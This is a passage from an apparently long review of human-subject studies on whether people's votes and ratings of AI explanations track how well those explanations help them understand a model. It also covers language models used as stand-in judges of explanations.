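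They recruited 100 people to rate each label on its own, from 1 to 5, for how many of its concepts matched the photos, had the right level of detail and were relevant to the model's task. This let the oldest method's labels appear with the photos that had produced them. The oldest method still scored only 1.51 for relevance on the bird model, compared with 4.30 for the new method, so separate ratings did not remove all of its disadvantages.

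Separate ratings also hid a fault in the second method. Its label for a bird neuron was often just "bird", even when most of the photos highlighted only heads or wings. Participants still scored the method 3.22 for level of detail, almost the same as the new method's 3.27. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest two reasons. Some raters never saw a more specific label, so they had little reason to mark "bird" down. Raters were also pushed towards one end of the scale when a label had only one concept, because that concept was either right or wrong, and they tended to be generous.

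A direct comparison would probably have exposed the problem, since "bird" looks vague next to "blue bird's wing". Rating the explanations separately hid a difference that matters to anyone who wants to know what the neuron detects. The worry about the medical explanations was the opposite, that comparing them may have exaggerated a difference that hardly affects readers.

The decision not to use a ranking also meant that La Rosa and Gilpin could compare the methods only indirectly, through average scores, a drawback they acknowledge. The three methods also had to explain different neurons, 20 per method for each model, so some of the difference in scores could be due to the neurons.

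They were right not to rank the oldest method's labels against bird photos. But the other two methods both used those photos, so participants could have ranked them against each other fairly. A short vote on those two, after the ratings, would have tested the suspicion about "bird" directly and left most of the survey unchanged.

### Improving the ballot

The vote in Rossberg and colleagues had no "equal" or "neither" option. A medical result of 200 to 100 could therefore mean that people firmly preferred the easier version in 200 cases and the informative version in 100, or that they firmly preferred the easier version in 100 cases and guessed in the other 200, splitting about evenly. In the published model, people differed consistently from one another, which suggests that they were not mostly guessing. According to the model, about one person in five leaned towards the informative version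 in the medical data.

Adding a tie option would separate weak preferences from firm ones. "Both are equally clear" and "neither is clear" should be different answers, since only the second is a reason to rewrite both texts. Some people will choose a tie to save effort, so the researcher can also ask them which version they would pick if they had to, and can report wins, losses and ties separately.

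A vote also doesn't measure the size of a difference. If 70 of 100 people prefer one explanation, they may find it slightly clearer or much clearer. And the winning explanation may still not be good. In this study, both versions had average ratings close to 30, the midpoint of the scale.

Researchers can fix this by asking for an absolute score for every variant, not only for the winner as Taschdjian did. They should ideally collect the scores before the votes, showing each variant on its own, because people who have already voted may want to justify their choice. They could then also count how often people vote against their own scores. A simpler option is to ask voters whether their choice was slightly or much clearer, but this measures only the size of the difference, not how good either variant is.

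Even without vote splitting, the result depends on which variants are in the set, because voters can only choose an explanation they are shown. An obvious alternative to the easy-feature version would keep Gtp and add a few words to explain it. If people understood that version just as well, there would be less reason to choose different features for the model. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing several sets with one variant in common, publishing the result for every pair, and limiting their claims to the variants they tested.

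A weak baseline makes any new method look good, as Suh and colleagues complained. The informative version was a fair baseline in most respects, since it used the same template, the same number of features and a model that was about as accurate. However, Rossberg and colleagues don't report whether the two models made the same prediction in every pair. If the predictions sometimes differed, voters may have favoured the text whose prediction seemed more likely. Researchers can avoid these problems by using the strongest existing alternative as the baseline, preparing it as carefully as the new method, and leaving out cases in which the predictions differ.

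Results can also be compared with chance, which isn't always 50%. In *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, participants built an explanation for a claim by selecting arguments that defended it against objections. The researchers tested whether these explanations met formal definitions of a good explanation, such as having no unnecessary arguments. Randomly selected arguments would sometimes meet these definitions, so the researchers compared participants' explanations with two baselines, one naive and one simulated. Participants' explanations met the definitions more often than either baseline, but the researchers advise care in interpreting this as a preference.

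Order effects are easier to deal with. Suppose 20 of 100 voters always choose the explanation on the left, and 70% of the others prefer version A. If A is always on the left, it gets 76 votes. If each version is on the left half of the time, A gets about 66. Random order removes the advantage of being on the left, but it also moves the result closer to a tie. Researchers should report how many votes went to the left-hand option so readers can judge how large the problem was.

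Length can affect votes because people notice it immediately. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, the properties people mentioned most often for each type of explanation mostly described how much information it gave, such as "detailed", "simple" or "brief". Making the variants the same length usually solves this, and using a fixed number of features in a fixed template makes the lengths nearly equal. But padding a short text may make the text worse, and some methods produce long explanations by design. In those cases, researchers can write a short and a long text for each method and compare methods at the same length. This takes twice as many texts but shows how much of a method's lead comes from its length.

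## Whether people understand better with the explanations they prefer

Better wording and a balanced order make a vote fairer, but only a task with right and wrong answers can show whether people understand more with the explanation they prefer. Most of the studies below that compared results on such a task with votes or ratings found that the two did not always match.

Researchers have compared preference with understanding in different ways. Some check whether a person who rates an explanation highly then answers the question about it correctly. Others check whether the group does best with the explanation most people favour, or whether each person does best with their own favourite. A positive result on one of these checks doesn't imply a positive result on the others.

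### The early warnings

In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran 39 simulation tests with 32 students, who made 2,166 predictions using one of five explanation methods in each test. The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

In the counterfactual test, students rated an explanation and made a prediction for each case, so Hase and Bansal could check whether higher ratings went with more correct answers. For film reviews, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between a rating of 5 and a rating of 4 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. For data on people's incomes, it was −2.6 to +5.3. Both intervals include zero, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict correct answers. They add that this doesn't show there is no link. The intervals also allow for a useful one, since at the upper end people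 would be about 15 points more accurate with explanations they rated 6 than with those they rated 3.

The averages for the five methods don't show whether people understand better with the explanations they prefer, either. LIME had the highest average rating in both datasets, and on the income data it was the only method that clearly improved predictions, by 11 points. A composite of several methods had the second-highest rating in both datasets, but improved predictions on the income data by only 0.3 points. Across the five methods, average rating and average improvement correlate at about 0.5 in each dataset, but with so few methods, chance would produce a correlation this strong more than a third of the time.

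A year earlier, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, had found that people gave higher ratings to explanations they could use faster. Of the 900 people they recruited for six online experiments, fewer than 400 passed the practice questions. The explanations were sets of rules about which foods or medicines suit particular aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. They varied the number and length of the rules, the number of new concepts in them, and how often terms were repeated. After each question, and before learning whether their answer was right, participants rated how easy the explanation was to use.

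Each extra concept added about six seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer and made the explanation about 0.2 points harder on a five-point scale. But it had no significant effect on how many answers were correct, and neither did any of the other changes to the rules.

The explanations in these experiments hardly differed in how many correct answers they produced, so this doesn't show that ratings are bad at identifying the one that produces more. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made any effects show up in response times instead. They also point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so a quick task may feel like a good one. Ratings did follow accuracy across question types, since people found questions about a changed input harder than simple predictions and also got more of them wrong.

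Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave the third warning in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates it classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw both types.

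One group predicted what the AI would decide, and another group made the decision themselves while they could see the AI's recommendation and explanation. At the end, everyone chose which version of the AI they preferred.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's decision (183 people) | Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| | Correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Make the decision (65 people) | Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
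| | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The majority preference reversed when the task changed, so a vote by people who are studying explanations may not predict what they would choose when using them for a task. In the decision task, people also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the type of explanation they preferred. They didn't notice the difference, since they agreed equally with "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" for both types.

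Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy, so their study doesn't show that people did worse overall with the explanations they preferred. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, and at that rate the figures in the table work out at about 74% correct with the plates and 73% with the ingredients. If the AI had been wrong less than one time in six, the same figures would put the ingredients slightly ahead. The 63% majority is only just significant with 65 people, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

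Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants examine the explanations more closely. If so, asking voters to write down their reasons, as the loan study did, may change their votes.

### When the favourite gives the worst results

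The clearest conflict between votes and performance comes from Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. They trained three programs to drive a car on a simulated motorway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched each car in four situations and judged which of two behaviours it prioritised.

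The explanations came in three formats. The first was a video that showed what the car did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-choice action. The second was a bar chart of how much of each type of reward the car expected. The third combined the video and the chart. In the first experiment, 115 people each saw either one format or a set of clips with no explanation. In the second, 49 people used all three formats and then ranked them.

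| Format | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | not tested | |
| Video | 42% | 40% | First for 28 of 49 people |
| Bar chart | 45% | 48% | |
| Video and chart | 64% | 63% | Last for 26 of 49 people |

People did best with the combination, but more than half of them ranked it last. More than half ranked the video first, although they got the fewest answers right with it. Subtracting worst votes from best votes would still put the video ahead of the combination. Even if the video had received as many last-place votes as possible, and the combination all the remaining first-place votes, the video would score +0.14 and the combination −0.10.

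The combination, which received 26 last places out of 49, was in some ways hard to understand. One participant called it "too confusing for me", though another, in the first experiment, had found the two explanations more confusing separately. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the combination overloaded people, but it still gave them information they could use.

Everyone in the second experiment saw the combination last, so practice could have improved their answers. But the first experiment found almost the same gap between people who each saw only one format, so practice is unlikely to be the main reason. There is no such check on the ranking. By the third format, people may have been tired, or annoyed at seeing the video and the chart again, which could account for some of the last-place rankings.

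It's also unclear whether the video and the chart did better than random guessing, as Amitai and colleagues say they did. If every question had only two possible answers, like the example they print, guessing would score 50%, and only the combination scored higher.

The same 49 people gave the three formats almost identical satisfaction ratings, from 5.04 to 5.16 out of 7. As in the study by Rossberg and colleagues, comparing the explanations revealed a preference that the ratings did not show. Here, though, a designer who followed that preference would have chosen the format with the fewest correct answers.

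Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, found a less complete mismatch between preference and understanding. Their 29 participants watched a simulated rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation of its current move, and then predicted the next move again. In a separate task, they compared pairs of explanations and marked on a five-point scale which one helped them more to understand the next move.

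The explanations came from four sources. In the new method, a language model writes an explanation from a short list of rules, which come from a decision tree that imitates the agent. In the second, the language model is given a sample of the agent's past moves instead of the rules. The third source was a fixed template filled in with the rules, and the fourth was a human expert.

| New method compared with | Predicting the next move | Preference |
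|---|---|---|
| Explanation from past moves | New method much better | No significant difference |
| Fixed template | New method much better | New method preferred |
| Human expert | No significant difference | Expert preferred |

The two measures agree in only one of the three comparisons. The largest gap is in the first row, where people found the two methods about equally helpful, but the odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with the new one. For example, if people were right 30% of the time with the explanations from past moves, they would be right about 86% of the time with the new ones.

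The explanations from past moves may even have been worse than no explanation. The new method improved the odds by a factor of four compared with no explanation. Together, the two ratios imply that people who read the explanations from past moves had less than a third of the odds they would have had with nothing to read. Zhang and colleagues don't test this comparison directly, so it is only a rough estimate. It fits with interviews in which some participants said they could see that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy, but liked it as much or more because it could have been true of some other agent.

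This study asked participants which text helped them understand what the agent would do next, rather than which they liked. Even with that wording, their answers didn't reflect a large difference in how well they could predict the agent's actions, so a well-worded question is not enough. The results call for some caution because the participants were university students, and because 29 of them supplied the 81 comparisons in each of the first two rows, so those comparisons aren't independent. Finding no significant difference between the new explanations and the expert's also doesn't show that the new ones are just as good.

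### Whether each person knows what suits them

A format could win a vote and still be wrong for many of the voters. People may be good judges of what works for themselves even if they can't judge what works for everyone. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, tested this with 30 people who directed a simulated self-driving car through a city full of roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree, or a picture with the important regions highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanations for these mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather, which participants had learned beforehand to look out for.

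People clearly preferred the sentences, followed by the pictures and then the trees. They also did well with the sentences on most measures of performance, accepting fewer wrong suggestions than with pictures and deciding faster than with trees. A researcher who had only asked for a ranking would have picked a good format for this task. However, people made consecutive mistakes least often with the trees, the format they liked least. Silva and colleagues suggest that the trees made it easier to see why the last decision had been wrong.

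Grouping people by favourite format showed no sign that each group did better with its own favourite. Those who favoured the pictures, for example, did not do best with pictures. This is weak evidence, because dividing 30 people by preference leaves small groups, especially when one format is much more popular than the others. But it does not support the idea that people choose the format that suits them.

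A second study with 60 people tested what happens when a system acts on such preferences. One version of the assistant chose formats based on the participant's feedback alone. Another also considered how likely the participant was to make a mistake. When a mistake seemed likely, it switched to the format that had worked best for that person. People accepted more wrong suggestions and took longer routes with the version that only followed their preferences.

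They also gave that version more positive feedback while driving. Afterwards they seemed to think it had suited their preferences less well than the balanced version, although this difference wasn't significant. People may therefore favour different things when they vote after every explanation than when they vote at the end of the day, perhaps because by then they know how the journey went.

The second study is more useful than a correlation because it changed how the assistant used preferences and measured the effect. But it was small, with 60 people spread over four comparisons, and the test was rather artificial, since participants only had to notice an irrelevant word or feature to reject bad advice. The balanced version did no better than an assistant that always used sentences, so the simpler approach of giving everyone the group's favourite would have worked as well.

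### The strongest case for votes

In *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024) report much closer agreement between preference and performance. They studied systems that answer questions about tables, such as whether a statement about a team's results is true. Their method, Plan-of-SQLs, divides a question into small steps, runs each as a database query and highlights the cells it used. They compared its explanations with those of three earlier methods.

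The paper reports a correlation of 0.79 between how highly the explanations ranked and how often a reader could predict the system's answer from them. The correlation between ranking and how often a reader could tell whether the answer was correct was 0.70. The paper concludes that rankings could help to select useful explanations with fewer expensive user studies. If this were true of people, it would support using their votes to choose explanations.

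But three OpenAI language models, not people, ranked the explanations, and the correlations also use the models' own predictions. Each correlation is based on twelve points, one for each combination of three models and four explanation methods. The reported p-values, 0.002 and 0.011, treat these points as independent, but they aren't, because the three models are related and judged the same four methods. Averaging the prediction results over the three models raises the correlation to 0.93, but with only four points left, the p-value is 0.07.

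People took part only in the prediction task. The 32 volunteers, all computer science students, made about 200 predictions with each method.

| Method | Average rank from the models (1 is best) | Correct predictions, models | Correct predictions, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-of-SQLs | 1.30 | 83.9% | 93.0% |
| Chain-of-Table | 1.92 | 78.7% | 84.3% |
| DATER | 3.15 | 77.3% | 86.5% |
| Text-to-SQL | 3.63 | 71.5% | 83.7% |

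People made the most correct predictions with the method the models ranked highest. Chain-of-Table came second in the models' ranking and DATER came second in people's accuracy, but accuracy with the two differed by only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Across the four methods, the models' rankings and people's accuracy correlate at 0.71. With so few methods, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 29% of the time. The volunteers also chose which method to work with, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

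The study gives some evidence that language models can pick out the best of four explanations by ranking them. These figures don't show that human votes predict human performance. The next section discusses whether people would rank the explanations the same way as the models.

The task may also explain why the agreement was so close. Readers in the test by Nguyen and colleagues predicted the answer to the same question that the explanation was about, so they could often get it right by following its steps to the end. A clear explanation was therefore nearly enough for a correct prediction, and clarity was among the criteria the models used for their rankings. The tests by Hase and Bansal used new cases, so readers could not simply follow the explanation to the answer.

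The steps Plan-of-SQLs shows are the ones that produce the answer, except in the small share of cases where a query fails and a language model answers directly. A reader who understands the steps therefore understands how the system reached its answer. This suggests that votes deserve more trust when all the variants are faithful and differ mainly in how easy they are to follow. Most methods for explaining neural networks can't guarantee faithful explanations.

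### Clear but no help

Preference and performance differ partly because readers can't see from an explanation alone what it leaves out. Hase and Bansal describe a film review that begins "A bittersweet film", which the model classed as positive. One method, called Anchor, explained this with a single word, "bittersweet". That explanation is easy to understand, but it only covers reviews that contain the word. Students had to predict the output for a version in which "bittersweet" had become "teary" and some other words had changed, so the explanation was no use to them. With explanations from all the methods, students got 7 of 13 answers right.

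Someone voting on the Anchor explanation would have had no reason to mark it down, because it was short and plausible, and its gap appeared only when somebody tried to use it on another case.

The effort an explanation takes probably matters too. The alien experiments showed that people tend to treat an explanation that is quick to read as easy to use. People may also dislike an explanation because it takes work. The combination of video and chart took more attention, and the decision trees took more time. People disliked both, but they gave more correct answers with the combination and repeated fewer mistakes with the trees. The extra work may be part of the reason they did better.

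Disliked explanations don't necessarily help people understand. The extra concepts in the alien rules slowed people down without making them more accurate, and Hase and Bansal's composite explanations contained more information but did not clearly help. People may vote a demanding explanation worst whether or not it helps them, so only a test can show whether it does.

### What people already believe

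Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of whether it follows from the premises. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. This argument is valid, but people are more likely to reject it than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) showed that this can change which explanation method appears best. They used two models that answer questions about a short text by selecting a few words from it. One was a good model that usually gave the answer a person would. They had trained the other to find the last word of the question and select the first place where it appeared in the text.

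The 123 participants had to predict which words the model would select. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten most important words highlighted, according to either plain gradients or integrated gradients. Both methods estimate how strongly each word affected the output, and integrated gradients is more elaborate.

| Model | No explanation | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
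| Good model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Model with the silly rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients with the good model, but plain gradients led by 11 points with the silly model. A researcher who tested only the good model, as most do, would have recommended the method that helped less when people's expectations were wrong. Without explanations, people predicting the silly model's answers chose the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the model's actual answer only 16% of the time, even though they saw its answer after every question.

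In a second experiment, 48 people looked at explanations from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When the good model was paired with the silly one, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, not a significant difference. When it was paired with a mediocre one, they were right 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. About half of the comments on integrated gradients in this condition said the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that those highlights may still have reflected the model's reasoning more faithfully, and that an expert might have made better use of them.

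Neither experiment included a vote, but both are relevant to studies that do. Voters have the same expectations as people who take tests, and voting gives them no feedback to correct those expectations. If the bank's model had refused Evan because he applied on a Tuesday, an accurate explanation would probably get a lot of worst votes, even though it would be the most useful one for predicting the next decision. Votes are therefore likely to be least reliable when a model behaves strangely, which is when people most need an explanation.

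The experiments also show a weakness in performance tests. If a model usually does what people expect, they can predict it fairly well from their own beliefs, so a good score is weak evidence that the explanation helped. This weakness could account for some of the apparent disagreement between votes and tests. González and colleagues recommend including models of different quality, or invented settings like the aliens. They also mention that time pressure makes people rely more on their beliefs, which is a problem when paid voters have a reason to hurry.

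### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also improve people's results just by convincing them to do what the model recommends. In the study of meals, anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time. People who saw recommendations without explanations were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. They didn't follow the AI blindly, since they corrected many of its errors, but the overall score doesn't show whether they understood it better or only followed it more often.

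How people do when the model is wrong matters because a persuasive explanation helps when the recommendation is right and hurts when it is wrong, while an explanation that improves understanding should help in both cases. People appeared to do slightly better with the ingredient lists than with the similar plates when the AI was right, and much worse when it was wrong, which is roughly what persuasion would produce. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people found the lists too demanding to check and relied on the recommendation instead, and that the lists may also have made the AI seem more competent. They didn't test either idea.

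They also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that used deliberately misleading explanations. People trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much with those explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Best votes would be a bad way to choose between such explanations, because the misleading one attracts people by hiding the bias.

Zhang and colleagues found that people may not notice false statements either. Participants marked anything in an explanation that seemed factually wrong or illogical, and their marks weren't significantly related to the actual errors. The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors, but their estimate is very imprecise. When an explanation contained an error, the odds that participants marked it as false could have been anywhere from a quarter as high to ten times as high as when it didn't. So it is safer not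 to count on voters to catch false explanations until a study shows that they can.

Researchers can address several of these problems with one short test of whether a popular explanation also helps people understand the model. The test should use new cases, including some where the model is wrong or does something unexpected, and researchers should report the results for those separately. The same people should also vote, so researchers can check whether they do better with the variants they chose. Most of the studies below published only group results, so readers can't tell whether the people who preferred an explanation were the ones who did badly with it.

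Evidence about worst votes is especially limited. Only Amitai and colleagues count last-place votes, so the best direct test of whether people do worse with an explanation they reject is based on 49 people and one format, which they always saw after the others.

| Study | Preference measure | Performance measure | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | Rating of ease of use | Speed and accuracy in applying rules | Yes for speed, no clear trend for accuracy |
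| Hase and Bansal | Rating from 1 to 7 | Predicting the model's output for altered inputs | No evidence of a link, but a moderate one is possible |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Choice between two types | Judging the fat content of meals with an AI's help | No when the AI was wrong, and no clear difference overall |
| Amitai and colleagues | Ranking of three formats | Judging which behaviours a driving program values | No, the format with the most correct answers often came last |
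| Silva and colleagues | Ranking survey on three formats | Rejecting wrong directions | Mostly yes for the group's favourite, no sign of it for individual favourites |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairwise comparison on a five-point scale | Predicting an agent's next move | In one of three comparisons |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ranking of four methods by language models | Predicting and checking a system's answers | Yes for language models, not tested for human rankings |

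## Language models as substitutes for human voters

Votes are easier to collect than results from tests of understanding, but researchers still have to recruit the voters. Language models can rank explanations in seconds, as three did in the table question-answering study, so researchers have begun to test them as replacements for human voters. Rankings suit this use better than ratings do. If a model rates every explanation one point higher than people would, its average ratings are wrong, but it still puts the explanations in the same order as people do, which is all a researcher needs to choose a variant.

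*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives a similar reason for checking a model judge by comparisons instead of scores: a person and a model may start from different baselines. On 100 pairs, one human annotator and the model gave the same answer 64 times and opposite answers 3 times. In the remaining 33, one had a preference and the other did not.

### Why the order might survive

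Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, set out the argument formally. They tested multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, as stand-ins for participants. They treat a model's average for each explanation as the human average plus an error. The model is then certain to put explanations A and B in the human order if

|error for A − error for B| < |human average for A − human average for B|

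Suppose people give A an average rating of 5.0 and B an average of 4.4. A language model that gives them 6.1 and 5.7 overrates them by 1.1 and 1.3. These errors differ by 0.2, which is less than the 0.6 gap between the human averages, so A stays ahead. If the model overrated B by 1.9 instead, it would give B 6.3 and put B ahead. A's lead would grow if the model overrated A by more than B.

The argument depends on two working assumptions. The first is that the model has learned response patterns relevant to the task, so its answers follow people's, though imperfectly. The second is that the explanations differ in kind, for example a counterfactual explanation versus none.

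The inequality is just arithmetic, and researchers can't check it without the human averages that the model is supposed to replace. They therefore have to rely on the assumptions, and many votes on explanations don't meet the second one. Evan's three texts, for example, differ only in their advice.

Small differences in wording are also a problem for the first assumption. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), rewording the items changed human ratings by 2.20 points on average but GPT-4's by only 0.42. A model whose ratings hardly change with wording could easily fail to show that some people find a piece of advice condescending.

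### The evidence from five studies

Kenny and colleagues adapted five published studies with human participants and ran them on 14 models. They then correlated each model's order of the conditions with the human order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

| Study | Measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule from examples | Correct answers, 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Judging incomes with an AI's help | Correct answers, 3 conditions | 0.67 |
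| Improving a diabetes model | Accuracy of the improved model, 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Film recommendations | Stated likelihood of seeing the film, 6 conditions | 0.76 |
| Changes needed to get a loan | Stated willingness to make them | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best with 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst with 0.31.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because three of the studies had only three conditions. With three conditions and no ties, a random order has a correlation of 0.5 or 1 with the human order half of the time. A correlation of 0.5 means that the model swapped two neighbours, possibly including the winner. In those three studies, the models produced the exact human order in 18 of 42 attempts, while random orders would match it in 7 on average. That is clearly better than chance, but the 42 attempts weren't independent, because related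 models were tested against the same three human orders.

None of the five studies collected votes. Three measured how well people did on a task, and two asked for ratings. The loan study only checks whether models' answers, like people's, show less willingness to make larger changes, so it doesn't compare explanation methods. Kenny and colleagues also had to change the materials. For example, people learned about blood alcohol, while the models were given an invented rule with anonymous variables to learn, in case their training had already covered the real one.

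Across 26 comparisons between conditions, more models reproduced the human order when the human difference was larger (a correlation of 0.54). The inequality predicts this, but it also means models are most reliable where a small human study would probably have been enough. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement user studies, for instance to choose which methods to test on people.

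Models don't always match human rankings better than they match human scores. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human reviewers on 70 student research proposals. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the human average by 0.48 points, compared with 0.57 for an individual reviewer. But its rankings agreed less with the reviewers' average ranking than an individual reviewer's did (0.42 against 0.57, where 1 is the same order). The human figures look somewhat better than they should because each reviewer is part of the average. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores were about as close as a reviewer's, but its rankings were almost unrelated to the human ones.

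Asking one model many times is also different from asking many people. Kenny and colleagues divide the variation in human answers into randomness within each person and differences between people, and point out that sampling a model repeatedly doesn't show that it reproduces the differences between people. A model's answers could match the near-tie between Amir's loan texts without showing that people were divided about them.

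### A panel of models for image explanations

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to replacing actual votes. It studies concept bottleneck models, which classify an image by first detecting named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Each explanation lists up to five concepts that contributed most to the prediction.

People saw an image, its correct class, and the predictions and explanations of two models. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. With 300 images and three pairs per image, there were 900 items, and three people judged each one. Karadag and colleagues merged the two kinds of tie and counted any answer given by at least two of the three people as a consensus:

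- 619 items (68.8%) had a clear preference.
- 172 items (19.1%) had a consensus tie.
- 109 items (12.1%) had no consensus.

Requiring only two out of three people to agree is a low bar, because at least two would have agreed on 81% of the items if everyone had clicked the four buttons at random. All three people agreed on 31%, compared with 16% for random clicking. Because the ties are merged, a "consensus" can also consist of one person who found both explanations good and another who found both bad.

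The panel consists of five fairly small models that anyone can download. Each model scores one explanation at a time from 1 to 9, without seeing the other. The explanation with the higher total score wins. For example, scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6 beat scores of 6, 6, 7, 5 and 7 by 32 to 31. Agreement is the share of pairs for which the panel's result (one explanation, the other, or a tie) matches the human consensus.

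| Human answers included | Any consensus | Unanimous | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 70.7% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Clear preferences and ties | 56.9% | 75.6% | 34.9% |

The panel does better when people agree with one another, which is expected if some of the two-to-one majorities are noise. But the unanimous results may be imprecise, because the percentage for clear preferences could come from as few as 24 comparisons.

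Ties are a bigger weakness than the table suggests. The published percentages are consistent with 210 matches in 297 comparisons when images with ties are excluded, and 343 in 603 when they are included. At three comparisons per image, these totals correspond to 99 and 201 images, so the 70.7% figure covers only a third of the images in the study. On the 102 images with at least one tie, the panel matched 133 of 306 comparisons, or 43%.

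The scoring method probably explains much of this. Totals run from 5 to 45, so two explanations will seldom tie, and a one-point lead counts as a preference. This also helps the panel when the human answers contain no ties, because a single model often gives two explanations the same score, which then counts as a mistake. The best single model matched 63.3% of the clear preferences, well below the panel, but with ties included it matched 57.5%, slightly more than the panel. Requiring a minimum lead before declaring a winner might help, but researchers would have to choose that lead on one set of images and test it on another.

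Karadag and colleagues chose this panel from 21 combinations of scale and judge because it agreed best with the human answers, so it may agree with people a little less on new images. They then used it to rank two methods that weren't in the human study, including CaBM, which some of them had developed. CaBM came first on both image collections for which it was available, but no human votes support that result yet.

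### Order, length and familiar writing

Karadag and colleagues also tried showing a model both explanations and asking it to choose. Swapping the explanations' positions changed the answer in 17.2% to 33.2% of comparisons, depending on the model, so they used separate scores for the benchmark. The panel therefore predicts votes from ratings, even though votes and ratings of the same explanations can give different results.

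Other studies found similar problems with ordinary text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that, on every criterion tested, model judges favoured whichever response came first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that position mattered most when a model had to rank a list directly, as a ballot with three or more variants requires. Averaging the results over every order removes the advantage of coming first, but an answer that depends on the order is still weak evidence about the explanations.

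Most evidence on length bias comes from chat and speech responses, not from explanations of model outputs. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a 17.3% bias towards longer responses in model judges and a 12.9% bias in people. The bias varied by model in *PRIMEAPE*, where GPT-4o-mini favoured long responses much more than people did and two smaller models favoured them slightly less.

The amount of information in an answer can mislead model judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers about images. The judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was wrong in half of them. Human voters also tend to favour explanations with more information, so model judges could agree with them because of a shared bias.

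Model judges may also favour their own writing. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), models ranked their own explanations higher than other models ranked them. Researchers who use a language model to write explanations should therefore use a different model to judge them.

### Predicting a preference or predicting a benefit

Even a model that predicted every human vote correctly would measure understandability no better than the votes do. In the driving study by Amitai and colleagues, its lowest-ranked format would be the one with which people gave the most correct answers.

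A language model's agreement with human votes is weak evidence that it can identify explanations that help people, because votes are an imperfect measure of understanding and the model predicts them imperfectly. Suppose votes correlate at 0.5 with how well people understand the explanations, and a model's rankings correlate at 0.7 with the votes. If the model's errors are uncorrelated with understanding, its rankings correlate with understanding at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.97.

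In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five common methods. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of 48 people, who each rated six explanations from a single customer case. But for two of the methods, its faithfulness ratings correlated at −0.13 with the results of a technical test, which removes the features listed as important in an explanation and measures how much the explained model's output changes.

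The faithfulness ratings did correlate with stability (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly), with correlations of up to 0.75, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. The prompts named the explanation method and the type of model, so GPT-5.4 may have relied partly on information about them from its training data. Like a human voter, it had access to the explanation but not to the explained model's computation.

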